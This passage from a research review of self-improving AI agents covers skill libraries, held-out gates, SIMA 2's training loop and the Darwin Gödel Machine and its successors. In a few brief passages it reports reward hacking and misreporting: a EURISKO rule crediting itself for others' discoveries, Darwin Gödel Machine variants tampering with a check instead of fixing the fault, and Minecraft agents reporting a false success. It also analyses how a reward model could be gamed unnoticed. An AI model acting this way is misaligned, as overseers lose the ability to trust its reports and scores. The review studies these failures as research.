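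Near-duplicates make the right skill harder to find. *Skill++* (2026) counted the needed skills that an agent failed to select as its library grew. Similar, overly generic and duplicate skills accounted for 70.0% of these errors. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that duplicates also split the evidence about which skills work, because each copy gets only some of the uses. The problem may be smaller for stronger models. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o built up many narrow skills and seldom reused them, while GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library and used it more.

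Researchers disagree about how often agents overlook good skills. Li and colleagues found that agents usually open the human-written skills supplied with a task, so most failures happen after that. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents often fail to load such skills, and do worse when irrelevant skills sit beside them. When agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that lacked the ones written for the task, they did little better than with no skills. *SkillCenter* (2026) compared retrieved skills with a placebo of three irrelevant skills of the same length. Skills found by keyword search never beat the placebo. Supplying the one skill a task needed helped greatly, but only when the model lacked that knowledge.

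Many stored skills are also too narrow to reuse. LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving program, learned more than 20,000 lemmas, small proved results meant for reuse. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) checked LEGO-Prover's logs and found that about 6% of the lemmas reached the final proving step, where the program reused only one, once. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), also tested looser kinds of reuse, such as borrowing an idea from a lemma, and concluded that the lemmas were too specific. Voyager's skills transferred to a new map, but they consist of Minecraft commands and would not run in another game.

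*Evolving Agents* (Ranaldi, 2026) proposes a way around this narrowness. Its agent, EVA, has a controller that switches between observing and acting, and condenses what happens into abstract representations of states, actions and goals that leave out details of the particular situation. EVA uses these to plan, correct errors and choose what to learn next. In Minecraft, such an agent might store a general idea of smelting instead of separate programs for smelting five pieces of iron and three of copper. Ranaldi argues that this lets an agent adapt quickly to situations it was not prepared for. A good test of that claim, suggested by the LEGO-Prover audits, would be to count how often an abstraction formed on one task helps solve another.

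### What pruning achieves

Most remedies delete, merge or relabel skills. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent that deletes any skill it has not used for five rounds, and merges a new skill into an old one if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.8 (the maximum is 1). It also turns some useful skills into standing rules that appear in every prompt. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes an agent that uses websites and also suspends any skill whose recent success rate falls below 60%.

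Deleting unused skills risks losing those meant for emergencies, which may go unused for a long time. The forgetting rule in Conde and Thalmann's driver has the same drawback. Merging can also do damage. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes libraries in which a series of individually sensible edits overwrote useful skills. SCAFFOLD merges two skills only if they behave alike in every test situation, including disturbed ones. The method in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management* protects new skills until there is enough evidence to judge them, and permanently excludes skills that proved harmful.

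The measured benefit is mainly in finding skills. *Skill++* rewrites the description of each incoming skill to distinguish it from similar older ones. This nearly eliminated cases in which a similar skill displaced the right one, halved the crowding by generic and duplicate skills, and prevented most of the loss that came as the library grew. Rewriting a description does not fix errors in the skill's code, however. Human-written collections also need maintenance. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) had to prune and repair some of the SkillsBench skills before using them.

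### What held-out checks achieve

A stricter gate tests each change on held-out tasks, which the agent did not learn from. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built an agent, RSEA, around such a gate. Its model's weights are fixed, and it keeps written notes in three parts: a general strategy, short reusable skills, and step-by-step procedures. After each batch of practice tasks, the model rewrites all three. If $s^*$ is the best version so far, $\tilde{s}$ the new one, and $V$ the score on the held-out tasks, then

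$$s^* \leftarrow \tilde{s} \quad \text{only if} \quad V(\tilde{s}) > V(s^*)$$

The first $s^*$ is an empty set of notes, so if no rewrite beats it, the agent runs without notes, as plain ReAct. A rewrite that does at least as well as the current working draft can replace that draft, and the search then continues from the rewrite. The agent uses the rewrite in the final test only if it also beats $s^*$.

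Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with other note-keeping agents that used the same models. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single page of notes as it works, and Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures from successful attempts, but neither has a held-out gate.

| Benchmark | ReAct, no notes | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 65.4% |
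| τ-bench, customer service | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| WebShop, online shopping (average score) | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 | 0.460 |

RSEA's gain on ALFWorld is statistically significant. Much of it came from tasks that involve examining an object, where success rose from 6.7% to 26.7% after the agent noted that it should use the desk lamp first, advice that probably helps only in ALFWorld. On WebShop, every rewrite lowered the held-out score, so the gate rejected them all and RSEA did about as well as ReAct, while Dynamic Cheatsheet scored two-thirds lower than ReAct.

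Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reliability depends more on the gate than on the kind of notes, but their results only partly support this. Agent Workflow Memory also has no gate, yet it never scored below ReAct on these three benchmarks and beat RSEA on two of them. Without its gate, RSEA scored 100% on the ALFWorld tasks used to select its notes and 66.7% on new ones, which is severe overfitting. But the gated version scored only 67.3% on the new tasks, so the gate made it possible to estimate performance on new tasks accurately but didn't improve that performance much.

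The gate guarantees that the chosen notes do at least as well as no notes only on the held-out tasks. RSEA scored slightly below ReAct on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions, where it got 13.3% against ReAct's 16.7%. Both differences could be due to chance, since the tests had only 60 and 30 tasks, but a harmful change can also pass the gate by luck when the held-out set is small.

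## SIMA 2: a game-playing agent trained on tasks and scores from another model

SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, improves by retraining its model on its own attempts at tasks. Voyager and RSEA instead add code or notes around a model whose weights stay the same. One model from Gemini, Google's family of foundation models, sets SIMA 2's tasks and another scores its attempts, so the agent can practise in a new game without new human demonstrations. Google DeepMind announced the agent in November 2025, and *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) described it in full a month later.

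### Playing from the screen

SIMA 2 receives images of the screen and instructions in words, roughly what a human player gets. Unlike Voyager's programs, it cannot read the game's internal data. It replies in text, which a parser turns into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or answer the user. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius of New York University calls real-time play from images alone "hard mode".

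The SIMA Team tested ordinary Gemini models on its automatically scored tasks in ten games and research environments. Even after the team put considerable work into the prompts, Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, succeeded on only 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%.

SIMA 2 is a Flash-Lite model trained further in those ten environments. It first learned to imitate recorded play, most of it by people. In some sessions, a person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings. The agent then learned by reinforcement learning, attempting tasks while training strengthened the behaviour that earned rewards. At this stage, programs checked whether each attempt had succeeded.

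After this training, SIMA 2 succeeded roughly twice as often as SIMA 1, the previous version, and came close to experienced human players working under the same time limits. The SIMA Team also tested it in two games kept out of training: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. SIMA 2 managed 26 of the 50 types of Minecraft task, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played the games also struggled, succeeding at their first attempt on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

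### Tasks, attempts and scores

Up to this point, people had supplied the demonstrations and most of the tasks. The self-improvement loop replaces both in a new game:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from where it stands.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it, and the system records a video.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly, so unnecessary actions cost points. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
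4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience, which the next version of the agent trains on.

According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, SIMA 2 can improve at tasks it previously failed by training on another model's tasks and scores, without human demonstrations. The task setter can also receive the agent's results and set more tasks for the agent's weak skills, whereas Voyager's curriculum uses lists of completed and failed tasks.

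The SIMA Team does not give the formula for updating the weights from the scores. It also does not describe any check that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one.

Training depends on the reward model because most commercial games offer no internal data to confirm success. The SIMA Team calibrated the model using pairs of videos in which people had judged which attempt was better. The team adjusted the wording of the rubric until the scores tended to match those preferences on a small set of attempts.

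Agreement of this kind fixes the order of the scores but not the point at which an attempt becomes a success. Here is an invented example, in which the task is to put out a campfire and two possible rubrics score the same three videos:

| Attempt | Human ranking | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the fire and puts it out | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Wanders about, then puts it out | 2 | 60 | 75 |
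| Reaches the fire but leaves it burning | 3 | 40 | 55 |

Both rubrics agree with people on all three pairs. Under rubric B, however, the agent is credited with success even though the fire is still burning. The SIMA Team also collected yes-or-no judgements of success, which could reveal such an error, but it describes calibrating the rubric only in terms of pairs and does not report how often the scores agreed with human preferences.

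Agreement can also weaken during training. The agent learns to produce videos that score well, and these may look different from those used for calibration.

### Practice in ASKA

The SIMA Team first tried the loop in ASKA without the task setter, on a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries, opening the workshop hut's menu and sleeping in the shelter. The agent initially scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks, but did so on all of them after repeated rounds of practice and training. Its average score also passed that of people who had played the game for at least several hours. It learned, among other things, how to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

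The model that gave the training reward also produced the final scores, which weakens this result. If the reward model wrongly accepts some behaviour, training will encourage that behaviour and the final score will rise with it, so gaming the evaluator would be undetectable from the score. The comparison with people has the same weakness, since the reward model scored their videos too. The rubric also rewards directness. A person who looks around on the way to the berries loses points that an agent trained on the rubric has learned to keep, so the agent's higher average need not mean that it plays better.

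The SIMA Team had five people rate each video in its main evaluations of other games, and it had written automatic tests for ASKA that check the text on the screen. It did not report how the improved agent did on either kind of test. It does show examples of new behaviour, such as the extinguished campfire, so at least some of the rise in scores reflects real improvement, but how much is unclear.

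A second experiment in ASKA offers better evidence. This time the task setter chose the tasks, and its prompt steered it towards gathering, crafting, menus and building. The agent had trouble with the crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games, and the task setter focused on that menu until the agent could use it. A person then gave the agent instructions for the steps needed to progress in the game. The improved agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within the one-hour limit.

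Whether a shelter has been built can be checked in the game, so this test depends much less on the reward model's scores. It is still only partly independent, because the prompt had directed practice towards the skills that the test required, and a person supplied the plan during the test. The test shows that the agent learned to carry out more of the steps, but not that it could have worked out which step came next. The SIMA Team also does not report how many times the test was repeated, so the shelter is evidence of what the agent can do but little evidence of how reliably it can do it.

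### Generated worlds as a training ground

A single game contains a limited number of things to learn. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, can create new worlds from a description or an image. It is a world model, a network that generates what the player sees after each action, so users can explore the worlds it creates.

The SIMA Team divided a set of photorealistic Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. After training, the agent scored higher on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in the natural worlds, where it had not practised, such as reaching a red mushroom.

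The results in the held-out worlds show that the agent had not merely memorised particular streets and shops. Errors by the judge could still explain the results, because the same kind of reward model scored both sets of worlds, and a generated world has no game code to confirm that the agent reached the mushroom. The tasks were mainly navigation, so the experiment does not show whether practice in such worlds would teach crafting or combat.

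The SIMA Team calls this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, and hopes that such worlds will let agents keep learning indefinitely. POET is closer to that idea in one respect, because its obstacle courses change in response to what its walkers can do. The Genie 3 experiment used a prepared set of worlds and ended with a better agent, so it does not show whether the gains would have continued.

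*Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, a French news report, describes a successor to Genie that has sound and more accurate physics. A Gemini 3.8 Flash model acts inside its worlds, where it watches the images, splits goals into steps and checks whether each action worked. The report mentions no experiment in which an agent trains on the results.

### Abilities lost in training

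Retraining a model's weights can overwrite what the model knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A skill library avoids this risk. To limit forgetting, the SIMA Team mixed the recordings of play with some of Gemini's ordinary training data. The team then compared SIMA 2 with the original Flash-Lite model on three benchmarks unrelated to games.

| Benchmark | After imitation | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
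|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These losses are relative, so a model that had scored 80% in mathematics would score about 68% after a loss of 15.4%. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor. That is fair for programming, and in comparison with game-trained models that can no longer hold a conversation, but it understates the losses in mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss in mathematics but increased the losses in programming and science.

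All these figures predate the self-improvement loop. The SIMA Team did not publish the same benchmarks for the agent after it had practised in ASKA, or test whether it still played its earlier games as well as before. A person might accept some loss in mathematics for a better game companion, but a loop that runs for many generations could add a small loss each time. The reward model would not detect these losses because it scores only the current task.

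SIMA 2 also has a short memory, because it works with a limited window of recent images and text in order to respond quickly. It has trouble with long tasks that require many steps and a check that the goal has been met. The SIMA Team eased this by having Gemini Pro follow the video at a slower pace, issue instructions to SIMA 2 and keep a written summary. With that help, the agent built a campfire from a diagram. It still struggled with fighting, partly because fighting needs fast, precise control.

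Google DeepMind still presented SIMA 2 as its general game agent in August 2026. In *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), the company says the goals of a new research partnership include longer memory, planning over weeks or months, and learning new skills without forgetting old ones. The research will start in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one world.

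| Question | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of the agent's model |
| What recombines | No separate parts: attempts at many tasks go into one bank of experience, which trains the next version |
| Who sets the tasks | A Gemini model under the SIMA Team's prompt, or the SIMA Team itself in the fixed-task and Genie 3 experiments |
| Who judges | A Gemini model with a rubric, and in the ASKA progress test the game's own milestones |
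| What stays fixed | The rubric, the screen-and-keyboard interface and the short memory |

### Game agents in 2026

The SIMA Team concluded from the 3.2% and 7.0% results that competent play does not emerge from ordinary training on text and images. That conclusion no longer holds for newer general models, at least on short tasks in Minecraft. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft instructions that cover movement and mining, menus, and combat, and compared them with agents trained specifically on games, including their own, Script2Play.

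| Agent | Special training in games | Success on OpenHA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | None listed | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None listed | 74.3% |
| Script2Play | 150 hours of play by scripts | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None listed | 68.9% |
| Game-TARS MoE-mini | About 22,000 hours, mostly human play | 64.5% |

The SIMA Team used a different test from OpenHA, so the gap between 7.0% and 82.7% does not measure progress exactly, but it is far too large for the choice of tasks alone to explain.

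Speed is still a reason to train a small model for games. GPT-6.1 Sol typically takes about six seconds to respond, while Script2Play chooses an action every fifth of a second. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around this delay that requires no training. Its harness lets the model write a short program that monitors the screen and plays on its own until it finishes or needs help. The paper compares this harness with VISTA, an earlier one that allows one action per response, using GPT-6.1 Sol with both on two sets of browser games.

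| Games | Harness | Success with the game paused while the model thinks | Success in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFK-Bench | VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| AFK-Bench | AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |
| GameWorld | VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| GameWorld | AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

The model was the same throughout, so a lack of time to respond explained much of its apparent inability to play. In games that penalize standing still, AutoPILOT succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and VISTA in 16.7%.

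General models have also taken on much longer tasks than SIMA 2 could. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, dying 605 times, with no human help during the run. This goal is far beyond diamond tools, the furthest Voyager got.

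The method is closer to Voyager than to SIMA 2. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, received text instead of images, and shared notes on what they had learned, while the model's weights stayed the same. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting command. A helper function that avoids the quirk later appeared in 655 programs written by all four agents. The agents also made false reports. One of their programs reported a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. The game server logged the final victory, so the evidence for it does not depend on the agents' reports.

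It was a single run on Easy difficulty, so nobody knows how often such a team would succeed. Hobbyists' agents had beaten the dragon twice before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. Both had more help. One played in Peaceful mode in a world chosen beforehand, and the other had 37 ready-made tools.

Researchers who still train agents on screen images have moved away from having a model judge videos. For *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 16 simple practice games in which a program computes the reward from the game's internal data. The agent sees only the screen. The smaller of their two agents succeeded on 10.5% of 300 Minecraft tasks after imitating human play, and on 38.3% after reinforcement learning in the 16 games, none of which was Minecraft. The number of tasks it completed in at least half of its eight attempts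 rose from 20 to 136. This is stronger evidence of learning than SIMA 2's fixed-task result, because the test used different games and did not rely on the judge that had given the reward.

Ouyang and colleagues had to build their own games. Liu and colleagues used a coding agent instead. For a specified skill, the agent writes a game, its tasks, a program that checks success, and a scripted teacher that plays using the game's internal data. Script2Play learns by imitating the teacher's successful attempts from the screen images alone.

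A game must pass five automatic checks before its recordings enter the training data. To catch tasks that are too easy, one check confirms that a player who stands still, walks straight ahead or presses random keys rarely succeeds. The same check also tests whether success programs accept the wrong behavior. For example, if one task is to shoot all the red targets and its twin is to shoot all the blue ones, a teacher that shoots the blue targets must fail the red task. SIMA 2's published loop has no equivalent test of its reward model. The checks are limited, however, because the coding agent may adjust how strict a task is and try again up to three times.

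Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on about 8.7 hours of Minecraft each, one on human play and one on scripted play. On tasks left out of training, the copy trained on scripted play did better by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues also show that practising one skill can weaken another. A model that practised only dodging scored 0.744 out of 1 in a survival game it had not seen. When they added practice at running and jumping, the score dropped to 0.427, because the agent kept moving forward and fell sooner. Adding combat practice instead raised the score to 0.812, although both additions reduced dodging to the same share of the training.

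## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that rewrites its own program

SIMA 2 retrains its weights and Voyager adds to a library, but neither agent changes the code that runs it. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO, a program that could change more of itself. It followed rules of thumb, such as looking for special cases of any concept that is sometimes useful. The rules could also act on other rules, so EURISKO could edit a rule or combine parts of two, and keep the result if it led to good discoveries.

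Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule contributed to a discovery. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest possible worth because, Lenat found, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. The rules could have edited any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat blocked them from editing a small part of the program.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) why the method depended on how the rules were represented. AM, Lenat's earlier program, found mathematical concepts by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that these changes often produced another meaningful concept. Rules of thumb needed longer programs, and changing them slightly mostly produced nonsense. EURISKO therefore stored each rule as many short entries, such as when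 it applies and what it does, so that changing one entry often produced a sensible new rule.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a language model edits ordinary Python code, so the method does not rely on small random edits being meaningful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025; ICLR 2026) started from one simple coding agent and let it and its descendants rewrite themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change helped, whereas the DGM uses tests instead of proofs.

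### One round of self-editing

Each agent in the DGM consists of a foundation model, whose weights never change, and a Python harness, which the agent can rewrite. The agent tries to solve programming tasks from one of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in six programming languages. In both, a solution must pass hidden tests to count as correct.

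A round has five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM draws an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one improvement to the parent's code, in the form of a feature request.
3. **Edit.** The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code. The result is the child.
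4. **Test.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough it gets about 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench attempt 200.
5. **Store.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, the second step sometimes uses a goal that Zhang and colleagues wrote, such as submitting fewer empty solutions. When o1 diagnoses a failed task, it also sees the hidden tests, so a child could in principle have the answers built in. The prompt asks for general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes.

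The gate in the last step is much less strict than RSEA's, because a child that solves fewer tasks than its parent still gets in. Zhang and colleagues chose this because a weaker agent may have better descendants. In the SWE-bench run, two agents in the best agent's lineage scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

### Choosing the parent

The chance that agent $i$ becomes the next parent is

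$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises steeply as the score passes 50%. The second halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a third after two. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible.

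Here is an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 0.047 | 0.333 | 0.016 | 4% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 70% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 26% |

C has the best score, but B is the most likely parent because the DGM hasn't yet tried to build on it. Even A has a small chance of being chosen, so the DGM can return to an old design if the newer ones don't produce improvements.

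### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. The best human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The initial agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view a range of lines and replace one exact piece of text, provided it occurred only once in the file. One descendant checked its solution and started again if it was empty or changed only test files, making up to three attempts in all. Later agents wrote several solutions and had a model pick the best, or used a record of earlier attempts when making a new one.

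Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions. In the first, the initial agent made every edit, so new agents never benefited from an improved editor. The second kept no archive, and each round edited the latest working agent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reports that the best SWE-bench scores in the public logs were 39% for the first and 23% for the second. Both were well below the full system's 50%, but the comparison is not entirely even, because a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of either reduced version cost about $10,000.

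Zhang and colleagues ran the initial and best agents with other models to see whether the improvements depended on one model. The first row for each benchmark gives the model used during the search.

| Benchmark | Model | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
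| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results clearly support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search. On Polyglot, the other models gained only about one point. Switching the initial Polyglot agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score more than self-editing did in 80 rounds, so the choice of frozen model can matter more than the harness.

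Transfer between programming languages worked better. A DGM run using only Python tasks produced an agent that did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run using all six languages.

In a side experiment that used a different score, some versions gamed the evaluator by tampering with a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that researchers caught this because the archive records every change.

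### Always building on the best agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system, SICA, in which the best agent so far edits its own code to produce the next agent. Benchmark scores make up half of an agent's rating, and cost and speed make up a quarter each.

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. A time limit of only five minutes per task held down the initial score. Robeyns and colleagues note that much of the early gain came from editing files faster and more cheaply, so the overall rise overstates how much better the agent became at finding solutions.

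The gains nearly disappeared when the group ran SICA on competition mathematics and science questions. On these two benchmarks, o3-mini alone scores 87% and 79%, an average of 83%, while the initial agent built around it averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added hindered a model already trained to reason. They use the term saturation for cases like this, where a harness can add little because the model already does well alone.

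If SICA began with a poor idea, such as focusing on how to cache open files, its later proposals were often variations on it. The DGM can move away from a poor idea by branching from an older agent, although o1 may keep suggesting similar changes in its diagnoses.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Both systems treat a high score as a sign that an agent is worth building on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this is often wrong. Their system, HGM, judges an agent by its clade, which means the agent together with all its descendants. The estimate is the share of all tests taken by the clade that its members passed:

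$$\text{value}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose that two agents and their children have each taken 60 tests:

| | Agent's own passes | First child | Second child | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) | 21 (35%) | 75 of 180 (42%) |
| Agent Q | 24 (40%) | 33 (55%) | 36 (60%) | 93 of 180 (52%) |

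P is the better coder, but both of its children are worse than it. Perhaps P relies on a complicated workflow that breaks when edited, while Q is a simple program with a good editing tool. Since P and Q have the same number of children, the DGM's rule makes P almost twice as likely as Q to be the next parent, but HGM would favour Q.

To choose which agent to edit, HGM draws a random success rate for each agent that is plausible given its clade's results, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few tests have a wide range of plausible rates, so their agents still get picked sometimes, even when their estimated rate is lower. HGM also decides after every test whether to create another agent or test an existing one, while the DGM gives each new child a batch of tests even if it fails the first ones.

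Wang and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. The DGM's measure is the agent's own score. For HGM's estimate, they excluded the branch containing the best descendant. When they gave more weight to estimates based on more tests, HGM's measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.29 and 0.38 for the DGM's. Without the weighting, HGM's lead on SWE-bench was smaller, with correlations of 0.51 for HGM and 0.41 for the DGM.

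They then gave all three systems the same initial agent, the same models and up to 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computing time is large, though it comes partly from running more steps in parallel. HGM's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the DGM's solved 32 and SICA's 30, but these differences are small, and rerunning the experiment could easily change the order.

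A larger run gives better evidence that improvements from self-editing hold outside the benchmark. HGM used 8,000 tests to raise an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the improved agent scored 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same model.

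SICA and HGM differ from the DGM mainly in how they choose which agent to edit, so the answers in the next table are similar for all three.

| Question | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| What changes | The agent's Python code, including its tools, prompts and workflow |
| What recombines | Nothing from separate agents: a child has one parent and inherits all its earlier changes |
| Who sets the tasks | The benchmarks' makers; o1 or Zhang and colleagues choose what to improve |
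| Who judges | The benchmarks' hidden tests |
| What stays fixed | The foundation models, the diagnosis prompts, and the rules for the archive and parent selection |

Newer systems keep the archive but change how they use it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the editor compare how agents from different lineages handled the same task, so a child agent can benefit from what agents outside its own lineage did. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare agents in pairs and chooses parents by the resulting ranking.

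### Selection or better editing

Chance in the final test cannot explain the DGM's rise on SWE-bench. An agent that solves half of such tasks would usually score between 43% and 57% on a sample of 200, far above the initial 20%. But choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

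It is less clear that the agents understood their failures and fixed them. The DGM usually picks the failed task to diagnose at random, so Rong He could test whether an edit was more likely to fix that task than the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more for the chosen task. The diagnoses may still have been useful, because a general improvement could help with all the failed tasks equally.

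The average edit also added only 1.1 points on SWE-bench, typically repairing about seven tasks and breaking about six. Such edits can still produce a large gain through selection. If, hypothetically, every edit had an even chance of adding or removing six points, the gains and losses would tend to cancel out without selection. With perfect tests, the system could always build on the best agent in its archive, so each six-point gain would take two attempts on average, and climbing from 20% to 50% would take ten.

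Rong He simulated the DGM with edits that had zero effect on average, using the variation, test noise and failure rates measured in the logs. The best simulated score had a median of 51%, close to the DGM's actual 50%. Without an archive, the simulated run reached 24%, compared with 23% for the real one. Selection among good and bad edits would therefore have been enough to produce the DGM's scores, though the real edits may still have helped on average. An improvement found this way is still real, but finding it depends on tests that can distinguish good edits from bad ones.

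In a separate experiment by He, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The new instructions repaired that question 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time, but also broke 31% of the answers that had been right. The overall score fell by 19 points. In more than half of the broken cases, the answer ran too long or had the wrong format, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled both. In a second study, the model could not edit the format instructions, much as Lenat had protected part of EURISKO, and the average loss was one point or less. The clear gains came when He had planted a faulty rule that caused many failures at once.

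Zhang and colleagues chose coding because the same skill serves both the task and the self-editing. A better coder should write better changes to its own code, which would make the improvement recursive. In their design, one program is both the task agent, which does the work, and the meta agent, which changes it. A game-playing agent would lack this overlap, since playing better does not help it edit Python. (Hyperagents, a later system, makes the procedure for editing changeable too.)

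There is only weak evidence that agents that are better at coding also make better edits to their own code. HGM's correlations show that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, and even that modest link partly reflects inheritance, because a good agent's child starts with good code. Rong He found no sign that edits by higher-scoring parents added more points. The average gain per edit also fell by about two points every ten generations.

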